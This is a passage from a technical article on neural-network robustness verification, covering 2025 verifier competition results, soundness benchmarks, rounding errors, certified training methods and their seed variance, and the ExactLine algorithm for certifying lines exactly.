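No splitting rule is likely to avoid this for every network, because ReLU networks can encode hard logic puzzles. The SAT ReLU benchmark in the field's annual competition turns random logical formulas into networks with one hidden layer. Each input stands for a true-or-false variable. Part of the network computes the formula and the rest checks that the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, so a counterexample exists only if some assignment makes the formula true. A tool can stop once it finds a counterexample in one branch,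 but it must rule out every branch to prove that none exists. In 2025, three tools settled all 100 formulas. A fourth, PyRAT, found all 50 counterexamples but proved that none exists for only nine of the other 50 formulas.

A verifier can also split the box by halving the range of one input at a time. This works well when there are few inputs. The competition's aircraft collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, and their 186 queries originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2025 three tools solved all of them with a limit of 116 seconds per query. For images, the number of boxes can become unmanageable, since halving every input of a 32 by 32 colour image just once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

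NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses a technique from logic solvers to reduce the number of cases. When it rules out a combination of signs, it records the conflict so it can skip later cases that contain the same conflict.

### The 2025 competition

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares these tools on common problems. Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew during the evaluation, so Kaulen and colleagues report results for seven. Each benchmark is a set of related instances. At least half the participants voted for each of the 16 regular benchmarks, and fewer voted for each of the nine extended ones. The teams had to fix their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets.

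Each team chose one of three Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. One had 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor, and the other two had fewer cores and one graphics processor each. Whoever proposed a benchmark also set its time limits, which could total at most six hours, or 3.6 minutes per instance for 100 instances with equal limits.

A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an incorrect answer lost 150, and a timeout, error or "unknown" earned nothing. Speed earned no bonus. The organisers then rescaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100 points. α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, third. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 instances, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples.

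The next table covers the image-classification benchmarks whose input region is a pixel box. Each result gives the number of instances proved, refuted and left unsolved, in that order. A number in brackets is the count of penalised answers, and a dash means the tool has no reported result.

| Benchmark | Parameters | ε | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | not stated | 200 | 100 / 29 / 71 | 87 / 25 / 84 (4) | 61 / 25 / 114 |
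| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | not stated | 200 | 137 / 38 / 25 | 116 / 37 / 46 (1) | 68 / 35 / 97 |
| CORA (MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10) | 0.6–1.1 million | not stated | 180 | 22 / 131 / 27 | 21 / 131 / 28 | 20 / 128 / 32 |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 0.5–7.4 million | set per pixel | 100 | 94 / 5 / 1 | 94 / 5 / 1 | 95 / 3 / 0 (2) |
| Vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | about 70,000 | 1/255 | 200 | 125 / 0 / 75 | 67 / 0 / 133 | 83 / 0 / 117 |
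| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 138 million | not stated | 18 | 17 / 1 / 0 | – | 13 / 1 / 4 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 1 to 15 | 45 | 0 / 43 / 2 | – | – |

The traffic-sign radii are presumably on the 0–255 pixel scale. Each box in the MetaRoom benchmark encloses every image that a tiny camera movement can produce, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre, so each pixel has its own interval. As with the brightness line in the previous section, the box also contains many images that no camera movement would produce.

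The largest network, VGG-16, has the best results, but its instances range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Even a huge network may be easy to verify over a box that leaves almost every pixel fixed, so the 17 proofs don't show that α,β-CROWN can handle full-sized boxes on networks of this scale.

### Why "solved" is not "verified"

The competition counts an instance as solved whether a tool proves it robust or refutes it with a counterexample, so the solved share is useful for comparing tools but is a poor measure of how robust the networks are. On the traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 95.6 percent of the instances but proved none of them robust. On CORA it solved 85 percent but proved only 22 of the 180 instances (12.2 percent) robust. It solved 62.5 percent of the vision-transformer instances, its lowest share on the seven benchmarks, and proved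 all of those robust.

The proved counts also don't measure how robust a typical image classifier is, because the benchmark designers chose the instances for their difficulty. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images that ordinary CROWN bounds could certify and kept only a small share, around 18 percent, with known adversarial examples. For the vision transformers, they removed images that CROWN-like bounds could certify and images on which an attack with 1,000 restarts succeeded.

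This filtering can make classifiers with very different verified fractions look the same in the competition. Suppose that two classifiers each label 1,000 test images correctly. For the first, fast bounds certify 600 images and an attack succeeds on 200. For the second, fast bounds certify 100 and the attack succeeds on 700. Each has 200 images left for the benchmark, and a complete verifier proves robustness for 125 of them. The competition would report 62.5 percent verified for both, although the fractions over all 1,000 images are 72.5 percent and 22.5 percent.

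The real transformers classify only 59.8 and 62.2 percent of clean test images correctly. Certified accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, so their 62.5 percent can't be a certified accuracy.

Some of the samples are also very small. The traffic-sign instances come from three images for each of three networks, tested at five radii, so the 43 refutations concern only nine images. CORA includes networks from ordinary training and from two robust training methods, and its time limits are short to reward speed.

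The ReluSplitter benchmark shows that verification results depend on the verifier. It modifies existing problems by rewriting the network to compute the same function with more unstable units. The rewritten classifier labels every image as before and is exactly as robust, but its robustness is harder to prove.

### Testing the verifiers

The scores also depend on the answers being right. Counterexamples should be easy to check, but in 2025 some violated the property on the machine that found them and not on the organisers' machine, because the two rounded differently. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored everything twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by at most 10⁻⁶. The table above uses the second set of scores.

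On CIFAR-100, the choice between strict scoring and scoring with the tolerance decided who won. Under strict scoring, NNV took first place with 190 claimed proofs out of 200 instances and no penalties, while α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 counterexamples. These results total 219, so at least 19 instances counted as both robust and not robust. With the tolerance, NNV received 19 penalties and its score fell to zero. NNV includes a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain some of the conflicting claims.

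Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, tests directly for false proofs. The α,β-CROWN team created it and hid a counterexample in each of 50 instances, placed so that ordinary attacks tend to miss it. α,β-CROWN found all 50. NeuralSAT found 30 and wrongly declared 12 others robust. CORA, a tool from Munich that shares its name with the benchmark above, wrongly declared 18 robust. Strict scoring awarded points for these false proofs, and only the tolerant version penalised them. The organisers now plan to explore using known answers as the ground truth wherever they exist.

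#### Instances with known proofs

VeriStress-GT, by Troxell and colleagues, generates instances that are robust by construction. A verifier that reports a counterexample to one of them is wrong, and one that times out has failed to find a proof that exists.

One construction, similar to the two-pixel network, uses pairs of hidden units whose inputs move in opposite directions but always add up to the same positive number. At least one unit in each pair is therefore always active, and this alone guarantees a positive margin. Each unit can be inactive somewhere in the box, so a relaxation that treats the units separately includes the impossible case where both are zero.

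Another family begins with a small network that gives the same output for every image in the box, so the layers after it, however many, receive a constant and can't change the label. A third uses convolutional layers that shrink any change to the image by a fixed factor, until it is too small to affect the result. Others pair channels that differ only by a constant, or use attention layers in which one item is certain to dominate. Varying the depth, width or margin of each family can make the problem harder while the proof still holds.

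They ran five verifiers on 225 of these instances, with ten minutes for each, on a 32-core server:

| Verifier | Proved | False counterexample | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 (85.8%) | 0 | 32 (14.2%) | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 (83.6%) | 2 (0.9%) | 23 (10.2%) | 12 (5.3%) |
| PyRAT | 160 (71.1%) | 0 | 25 (11.1%) | 40 (17.8%) |
| Marabou | 122 (54.2%) | 5 (2.2%) | 41 (18.2%) | 57 (25.3%) |
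| nnenum | 102 (45.3%) | 1 (0.4%) | 45 (20.0%) | 77 (34.2%) |

The published breakdown by family adds up to 105 proofs for nnenum, so the tool's row may be slightly off. Its low total, like Marabou's, comes largely from network types it doesn't support. All five tools proved all 50 of the shrinking convolutional networks.

No tool was best on every group of instances. PyRAT proved all 14 instances with paired opposite units, in 21 seconds on average, while NeuralSAT proved six. For 31 networks with a box radius of at most 99.999 percent of the exact safe radius, NeuralSAT proved 27, nnenum 24, and α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Marabou 19 each.

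Many of the false counterexamples also come from these near-limit boxes. In the two-pixel network, a box at 99.9 percent of the safe radius has a smallest margin of 0.0003, a thousandth of the margin at the original image. A tool that treats very small numbers as zero can easily report a violation that isn't there.

Some of the "known" answers are more certain than others. For 22 instances built from polynomials, the proof holds only if the decision boundary stays outside the box. Troxell and colleagues checked this with a numerical search from 50 random starting points, but such a search could miss a crossing. For the near-limit boxes, the exact radius comes from a mixed-integer solver, and such solvers normally have numerical tolerances. Short algebraic proofs establish the answers for most of the other families.

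If every instance is robust, the test also can't reveal a false proof, because a tool that always answered "robust" would score perfectly. To catch false proofs, the paper adds boxes slightly larger than the exact safe radius. These exposed a bug in one popular verifier, which the paper doesn't name. A box is not robust if any other class can win somewhere inside it. The tool checked the classes in turn, but one of its routines returned only the last result. If class 3 could win and the last class couldn't, the tool would declare the box robust. The developers reviewed the report quickly and approved the proposed fix.

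#### What makes a box hard

A developer can't learn what to improve from a timeout alone, so Troxell and colleagues measured five properties of each instance without using any particular verifier: the smallest margin found by sampling, the looseness of interval bounds relative to that margin, the share of unstable units, the variety of gradients in the box, and the number of pixels the margin is sensitive to.

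For the two-pixel network at ε = 0.1, the smallest margin is 0.1 and the interval bound is −0.1, so the relative looseness is 0.2/0.1 = 2. Both hidden units are unstable, and the margin is equally sensitive to both pixels, so the last measure is also 2. In an older set of 90 MNIST problems, the final 16 had a relative looseness of at least 200,000, far above the rest. In a set of convolutional networks, seven hard instances had margins sensitive to more than 1,000 pixels, and at most two of the five verifiers could certify each one.

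The share of unstable units determines the worst-case number of branches, 2ⁿ, but it had little effect on timeouts when the margin was sensitive to only a few pixels. So 2ⁿ is an upper limit on the work but doesn't predict the running time.

### Running cheap verifiers first

Different verifiers succeed on different images, so combining them makes sense. One valid proof is enough to certify an image, so if one verifier fails to find a proof, we can run another. The few-pixel tool CoVerD already does this by trying linear bounds before an exact solver, and NNV uses coarse approximations first, then finer ones, and finally an exact analysis.

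Maleki and colleagues study the idea as a general method, with two incomplete verifiers, a fast one that uses linear programming and a slow one that uses semidefinite programming, which can also constrain products of variables and usually gives tighter bounds. In the MNIST example described earlier, where the certified share rose from 22 to 36 percent, the combination also cut the running time from 156 minutes to 72.

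The fast verifier certified 14 percent of the images. Skipping these would have saved about 22 minutes if the slow verifier spent the same time on every image. The actual saving was 84 minutes, so the skipped images must have been unusually slow to verify. This fits the paper's observation that the slow verifier often failed to converge. It also fits the fact that the percentages certified by the two methods, 14 and 22, add up to exactly the combined 36 percent, which suggests that they certified different images.

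They also apply the same principle within the slow verifier. The verifier starts with a few constraints, checks whether they are enough to prove the image robust, and adds more only if they aren't. A faster variant permanently drops constraints that rarely affect the bound, but certifies slightly fewer images. They report time savings of up to about 90 percent across their experiments. The MNIST network was trained with a semidefinite method and is small by current standards, so the gain is probably smaller for a tool like α,β-CROWN, which already starts with fast bounds.

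A cascade accepts a proof from any of its verifiers and then stops without running the rest, so if one verifier falsely declares an image robust, the cascade does too. Developers who care more about correctness than speed could instead require two independent tools to agree.

### Rounding errors

Neural networks usually use 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits and are about 3 × 10⁻⁸ apart near 0.3. For the two-pixel network, a box whose radius is 10⁻⁹ below the limit of 0.15 has a true smallest margin of 2 × 10⁻⁹. Rounding can hide a margin this small or change its sign, so a verifier that computes in 32-bit numbers may give either answer. Branch and bound repeats such calculations over many branches, and a single bound wrongly computed as positive is enough to make it discard a branch that contains a counterexample.

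A verifier can guard against floating-point error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say it maintains floating-point soundness, and it reported no false counterexamples in the VeriStress-GT tests. It still received two penalties on MetaRoom when the organisers allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Under strict scoring it had none, so the counterexamples that contradicted it apparently did not quite change the label on the organisers' machine. PyRAT may have been right in both cases. On SoundnessBench, however, strict scoring accepted false proofs, so neither rule reliably separates correct answers from incorrect ones when the margin is this close to zero.

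Even if the verifier rounds carefully, the deployed network may round differently, and Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity exploited this gap. The competition's disagreements between machines show that small differences also arise without an adversary. A practical precaution is to require a margin well above the likely rounding error, not just above zero.

The competition organisers suggest looking for counterexamples that hold on different hardware and, in the longer term, requiring tools to supply proofs that another program can check. For branch and bound, such a proof needs a bounding certificate for every final branch and a check that the branches together cover the whole box. The proof for the two-pixel network needs two certificates, but a proof for a query that took a million branches may need a million, which would make it much larger than the single-pass certificates that a system like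 TorchLean can check.

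## Training for verifiable boxes, and variation between random seeds

Training changes a network's verified fraction in two ways. It affects the network's true robustness, meaning how far images lie from a decision boundary, and how tightly a verifier can bound the scores. Brau and colleagues point out that these are logically independent. A network may be very hard to fool even though there is no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, even if its safe radii are tiny.

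Adversarial training produces networks whose robustness is hard to prove. At each step it attacks the training images and adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered images correctly. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained networks with all the main methods under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their best adversarially trained network for ε = 2/255 had a clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test images) of 89.18 percent. Under a strong attack, it kept the correct label on 72.42 percent of the images. They report its certified accuracy as approximately zero.

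That zero comes from ten images, none of which the verifier could prove robust within 1,000 seconds each. Zero out of ten is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 26 percent. But all ten adversarially trained networks in the benchmark gave the same result, so the general pattern is clear.

### The interval loss

Training lowers a number called the loss, averaged over the training images. For one image, the usual choice is

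loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ))

where the sum runs over the wrong classes and mᵢ is the correct class's lead over class i. To make a network robust over a box, we would like to minimise the loss at the worst image in the box. Finding that image is as hard as verification, so training has to use a substitute. Adversarial training uses the image that an attack finds. Certified training runs interval bound propagation and puts the resulting lower bound on each lead into the formula, so the network trains on the worst scores that the intervals allow, whether or not any image produces them. This gives

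attack loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ interval loss

For the two-pixel network at ε = 0.1, the smallest margin of 0.1 gives a worst-case loss of 0.644, and the interval bound of −0.1 gives an interval loss of 0.744.

Suppose training can adjust a weight w, so far fixed at 1, that multiplies the inputs to both hidden units. The margin becomes 0.3 − w|x1 − x2|, and its interval bound becomes 0.3 − 4wε. Lowering w to 0.5 raises the interval bound at ε = 0.1 from −0.1 to 0.1, so intervals alone now certify the box. The true safe radius also doubles, from 0.15 to 0.3. But the network is now less sensitive to real edges. The patch (0.8, 0.4), whose correct label is "edge", used to get an edge score of 0.4, above the fixed score of 0.3 for "flat". Its edge score is now 0.2, so the network mislabels it as "flat".

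The same thing happens on a larger scale in real networks. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, ordinary training reached 91.27 percent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while interval training reached 67.49 percent at ε = 2/255 and 48.51 percent at ε = 8/255. Interval bounds can also become extremely wide in an untrained network, so practitioners start with specially scaled weights and ε = 0, then raise ε slowly over dozens of passes through the data.

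Training with tighter bounds usually gives worse networks. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes the success of the loosest bounds to their smoothness and continuity, since training changes the weights in small steps and works poorly when the loss jumps.

### Smaller boxes and mixed losses

Newer methods use a weaker form of the interval loss and rely more on a complete verifier after training. SABR (2023) first runs an attack to find an adversarial image, then propagates intervals over a small box near that image instead of the full box.

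In the two-pixel network at ε = 0.1, the attack finds (0.6, 0.4). If the small box has half the radius of the full one, its centre moves to (0.55, 0.45) to keep it inside the full box. The first pixel is at least as bright as the second throughout the small box, so intervals give the exact minimum of 0.1, as they did after the split on x1 − x2. The small box covers only a quarter of the full one, and this calculation proves nothing about the rest, but training doesn't require that proof because the verifier checks the whole box afterwards.

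MTL-IBP, from 2024, mixes the two losses directly:

loss = (1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and setting α = 1 gives pure interval training. De Palma calls a loss "expressive" if adjusting a single parameter can move it continuously between the two.

The latest methods train the certified network, called the student, to imitate an adversarially trained teacher network. De Palma's CC-Dist makes the student imitate the teacher's last hidden layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which uses the teacher's class probabilities instead. The student receives an attacked image and is trained to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one, while a separate interval loss keeps the bounds tight. If the teacher gives "cat" 80 percent and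 "dog" 20 percent, the student's target is a "cat" logit that exceeds the "dog" logit by log 4, or about 1.4. With an ordinary attack loss, a larger lead for the correct class always lowers the loss.

A small weight α on the interval loss can be enough. AD-CERT uses α = 0.01 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, though it needs 0.5 at 8/255. When Melis and colleagues lowered α step by step on TinyImageNet (200 classes of 64 by 64 pixel images), clean accuracy and accuracy under attack kept rising, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

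### Current results

The next table gives percentages of all test images. CNN7 is a seven-layer convolutional ReLU network, the standard network for these comparisons. EDAC is an improved form of adversarial training, and IBP is pure interval training. The rows with the verifier MN-BaB come from Mao and colleagues. The "retuned" rows come from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), and the AD-CERT and SortNet rows come from Melis and colleagues. A dash means the source gives no figure.

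| Data set and ε | Training | Network | Verifier | Clean | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | EDAC | CNN7 | MN-BaB | 89.18 | ≈0 | 72.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | CNN7 | MN-BaB | 67.49 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR, retuned | CNN7 | α,β-CROWN | 81.96 | 64.11 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | CNN7 | α,β-CROWN | 79.87 | 64.54 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | CNN7 | α,β-CROWN | 79.21 | 65.08 | 68.39 |
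| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | EDAC | CNN7 | MN-BaB | 78.95 | ≈0 | 42.48 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | CNN7 | MN-BaB | 48.51 | 35.28 | 35.48 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | CNN7 | α,β-CROWN | 54.18 | 35.27 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | CNN7 | α,β-CROWN | 53.69 | 35.84 | 36.69 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | SortNet | – | 54.84 | 40.39 | – |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | EDAC | CNN7 | MN-BaB | 46.79 | ≈0 | 33.16 |
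| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | CNN7 | MN-BaB | 26.77 | 19.82 | 19.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | CNN7 | α,β-CROWN | 39.75 | 30.67 | – |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | CNN7 | α,β-CROWN | 40.06 | 28.19 | 31.14 |

SortNet, a 2022 design that isn't a ReLU network, has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255. By construction, none of its scores can change by more than the largest change at any pixel, so the predicted label can't change for any ε below half the gap between the top two scores. But at 2/255, its certified accuracy is only 56.94 percent.

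Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos retuned existing methods by trying 300 configurations per method and benchmark. They kept each configuration unless another was at least as good on both clean and certified accuracy and better on one. On TinyImageNet, the retuned MTL-IBP beats AD-CERT by about 2.5 points, although MTL-IBP is two years older and Melis and colleagues claim the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks in every setting they tested. Retuning helped older methods a great deal. At 2/255, it raised CROWN-IBP, which combines intervals with linear bounds, from 67.60 percent clean and 57.11 percent certified accuracy in the earlier benchmark to 76.33 and 60.94. At 8/255, retuned IBP certified 35.35 percent, almost the same as retuned MTL-IBP, so the newer losses have brought little progress there.

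The retuned figures are somewhat optimistic because Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos chose settings on the test images, as is common in the field. When they used held-out training images instead, every method did worse on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They conclude that earlier papers that chose settings on test images also overestimated performance.

### Fragile images and unfinished proofs

Clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy together divide the test images into four groups. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the percentages are:

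| Training | Misclassified | Flipped by an attack | Undecided | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDAC | 10.8 | 16.8 | 72.4 | ≈0 |
| CC-Dist | 19.0 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 59.8 |
| AD-CERT | 20.8 | 10.8 | 3.3 | 65.1 |
| MTL-IBP | 21.2 | 11.1 | 3.3 | 64.4 |
| IBP | 32.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | 56.0 |

The attack changes the network's prediction on about 11 percent of the images for every certified method. The methods differ mainly in how many images the network misclassifies and how many the verifier leaves undecided. For IBP, the true robust accuracy must lie between 55.99 and 56.10 percent, so a better verifier could certify almost no additional images. For EDAC, it could lie anywhere between about zero and 72.4 percent. Many of EDAC's undecided images are probably robust, since they survived a strong attack, but nobody has proved that they are.

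The MTL-IBP row uses the version by Mao and colleagues, and the CC-Dist row comes from a comparison in which Melis and colleagues gave both distillation methods the same teacher, settings and verifier. CC-Dist had higher accuracy under attack than AD-CERT (69.97 against 68.38 percent) but lower certified accuracy (59.80 against 65.20 percent). CC-Dist may therefore have produced the more robust network despite its lower certified accuracy, which is the number that papers report. The settings were chosen for AD-CERT, which probably put CC-Dist at a disadvantage. De Palma's own version of CC-Dist had a certified accuracy of 64.60 percent and a clean accuracy of 81.55 percent.

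At 8/255, verification leaves only 0.85 percent of the images undecided for AD-CERT, while the network misclassifies 46.3 percent and an attack changes the prediction on another 17 percent. Almost all further improvement there would therefore have to come from training. Longer verification times don't change the comparisons much. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image and found the same best configurations. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, this reduced the total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours.

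Measuring the verified fraction only among correctly classified images would hide the accuracy lost with interval training. At 2/255, that fraction is 83.0 percent for IBP and 82.2 percent for AD-CERT, but AD-CERT gives a correct, certified label to about 900 more of the 10,000 test images.

### Ten seeds on two data sets

Training starts from random weights and usually shuffles the images. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so two runs with different seeds produce different networks. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) measures how much the verified fraction changes between seeds.

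They trained ten four-layer residual networks on MNIST and ten on a NASA data set of Martian surface images, where the task is to detect frost. They shrank the Mars images to 28 by 28 greyscale pixels. Training was ordinary, with no attacks or interval bounds, and stopped once test accuracy reached 99.4 percent for MNIST or 84 percent for Mars. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images of each data set, with five minutes per image. The last column of the table shows how well a network's result on the first 50 images predicted its result on the other 50.

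| Data set | ε | Mean percentage proved | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.966 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 0.416 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.311 |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 0.455 |
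| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 0.576 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.733 |

Across random seeds, the standard deviation in ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points for MNIST and 0.198 for Mars. But Le and Cao report that the verified fraction differed by 83 points between the best and worst seeds. They compare these spreads with the largest improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, which range from 2.04 to 9.85 points and lack confidence intervals. They conclude that such results are likely unconvincing.

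The spread between the MNIST networks is too large for chance in a test of 100 images to explain. If each image were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation would be about 5 points, far below the observed 28.9. The two halves of the test also agree almost perfectly. With ten seeds, a standard 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation at ε = 0.007 starts at about 20 points, twice the largest published improvement.

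The Mars evidence is much weaker. At five of the six radii, the standard deviation is between 4.9 and 6.3 points, close to what coin tosses would produce. Le and Cao's significance test uses the sixth radius, where the standard deviation is 11.8 points. That is significantly more than 8.5 points, the second-largest published improvement (p = 0.0456), but not significantly more than 9.85. Picking the largest of six spreads makes a low p-value more likely, and a simple correction for six tries raises the p-value to about 0.27.

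They also take the low Mars correlations as a sign that a seed that happens to do well on one set of images may not do well on new ones. But 50 images may be too few to show which seeds are better. With ten networks, a correlation of 0.311 has a 95 percent interval from about −0.4 to 0.8, which includes both no relationship and a strong one.

The MNIST spread depends heavily on the choice of ε. The mean verified fraction falls by about 59 points between ε = 0.006 and 0.008, so two networks whose safe radii typically differ by 0.001, or about a seventh, can easily differ by 30 points in verified fraction. All ten networks would score near 100% at a much smaller ε and near zero at a much larger one, so the spread would almost vanish in either case.

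The experiment also cannot show whether the networks with fewer proofs are less robust or just harder to verify, because Le and Cao report proofs without matching results under attack. Training stopped at an accuracy threshold, so some networks may have trained for longer than others and may differ in more than their seeds.

### What one trained network can show

Applying the results from these networks to the 11 papers is the weakest part of the argument. Le and Cao used ordinary training, while many of the papers propose ways to train or build networks that are easier to certify, and such networks seem to vary far less between seeds. Melis and colleagues trained three seeds per method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The standard deviation in certified accuracy was 0.15 points for AD-CERT, 0.32 for CC-Dist and 0.90 for MTL-IBP. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos found at most 0.5 in their three-seed runs.

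Three seeds give only a rough idea of the spread. A measured standard deviation of 0.5 could easily occur if the true value were about 3, but would be very unlikely if it were 28.9. If the true value is 0.5, the difference between two single networks has a standard deviation of about 0.7, and gaps below roughly 1.4 points could easily be due to chance. AD-CERT's reported gains over the best earlier ReLU results on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are between 0.31 and 0.48 points, well inside that range, while the 8-point gap between IBP and MTL-IBP at 2/255 is outside it.

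The three-seed averages allow a fairer comparison at 8/255. AD-CERT averaged 35.78 percent, MTL-IBP 35.05 and CC-Dist 34.68. AD-CERT's lead over CC-Dist is about five times the standard error, so it is probably real under those settings. Its lead over MTL-IBP is only 1.4 times the standard error, too small to settle which method is better. A large search for good settings also adds luck, because a configuration that happens to get a good seed is more likely to rank first. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos retrained their winning configurations with three seeds, some were worse than others on both clean and certified accuracy.

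Le and Cao also argue against training many seeds and keeping the one with the highest verified fraction. They are right when the goal is to compare training methods, since the method with more attempts would have an unfair advantage. But this objection doesn't apply to a developer who needs one network to deploy, because a certificate applies to a particular network however the developer chose it. The MNIST results suggest that this selection can work, since the networks that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other. The developer would still need to measure the chosen network's verified fraction on images not used to choose it.

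## Certifying a line exactly

The methods described so far certify boxes with relaxations, case splits or special training. Along a line only one number varies, so a verifier can calculate a ReLU network's margin at every point, even if the network wasn't trained to be verifiable. Sotoudeh and Thakur published an algorithm for this, ExactLine, in 2019.

### Following the line through the network

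A line consists of the images Q + α(R − Q), with α between 0 and 1. An affine layer maps a straight line to another straight line and keeps the proportions along it, so the verifier only has to compute the layer's output at the two ends. The same is true of a ReLU layer if none of its inputs changes sign along the line. The line bends where an input changes sign, and ExactLine finds these breakpoints.

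Suppose that the value entering unit i is Qᵢ at the start of the line and Rᵢ at the end. In between it is Qᵢ + α(Rᵢ − Qᵢ), which equals zero at

α = −Qᵢ / (Rᵢ − Qᵢ)

If this number lies between 0 and 1, the unit switches on or off there, which adds a breakpoint. Otherwise, or if Qᵢ and Rᵢ are equal, the unit adds none. A straight line crosses zero at most once, so each unit in the first hidden layer adds at most one breakpoint.

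In the two-pixel network, take the line from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6). The value entering h1, which is x1 − x2, runs from 0.2 to −0.2, so the formula gives

α = −0.2 / (−0.2 − 0.2) = 1/2

The value entering h2 changes in the opposite direction and crosses zero at the same point. The line therefore has one breakpoint, at the evenly grey image (0.5, 0.5), which divides it into two pieces.

In a deeper network, ExactLine treats each piece as a new line and repeats the calculation for the next layer. Suppose a unit in the second hidden layer has the input h1 + h2 − 0.1. At α = 0, 1/2 and 1, this input is 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1. It crosses zero halfway along each piece, at α = 1/4 and α = 3/4, so this one unit adds two breakpoints.

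After the last layer, the verifier has a list of points from Q to R, and the whole network is affine between consecutive points. The method also covers convolutions, batch normalisation and max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window of a layer. Max-pooling adds a breakpoint wherever a different value in a window becomes the largest. Smooth functions such as tanh are not piecewise linear, so ExactLine can't handle them exactly.

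### From breakpoints to a proof

On each piece of the line where the network is affine, the correct class's score minus any other class's score is also affine, so if this difference is positive at both ends of the piece, it is positive in between. The correct class therefore has the highest score everywhere on the line if it has the highest score at Q, at R and at every breakpoint. Evaluating the network at these finitely many points is enough to certify every image on the line.

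On the line from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6), the margins at α = 0, 1/2 and 1 are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. All three are positive, so the line is certified. The smallest box around this line is the box of radius 0.1 from the earlier examples, which interval propagation could not certify.

The line from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.6) gives a different result. The value entering h1 now runs from 0.2 to −0.4, so the breakpoint is at α = 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. The margins at 0, 1/3 and 1 are 0.1, 0.3 and −0.1. The far end is a counterexample, and the line is not robust. The verifier can also work out where the label changes. On the second piece, the margin falls by 0.4 in total and reaches zero after falling by 0.3, which is three quarters of the way along the piece:

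α = 1/3 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 5/6

About 83 percent of the line keeps its label, and this share is exact.

Calculating the share takes a little more care with more than two classes, because the correct class can lose at both ends of a piece and still win in the middle. Suppose its lead over class B runs from −1 to 3 along a piece, and its lead over class C runs from 3 to −1. Halfway along, it leads both by 1. The verifier therefore has to find where each lead is zero and keep the part of the piece where all the leads are positive. In this example, that part is the middle half.

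ExactLine is complete, so if it finishes on every image, the verified fraction equals the fraction of images on which the network is robust. A difference between two networks' verified fractions then can't come from the verifier, as it can with boxes.

The method is exact except for rounding. Sotoudeh and Thakur compute in floating-point numbers, which can slightly misplace a breakpoint. The resulting error in the margin is roughly the displacement times the margin's slope. On the first line above, the margin changes by 0.4 per unit of α, so misplacing the breakpoint by a millionth would change the margin there by less than a millionth. This error matters only when the smallest margin is extremely close to zero.

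#### What samples can miss

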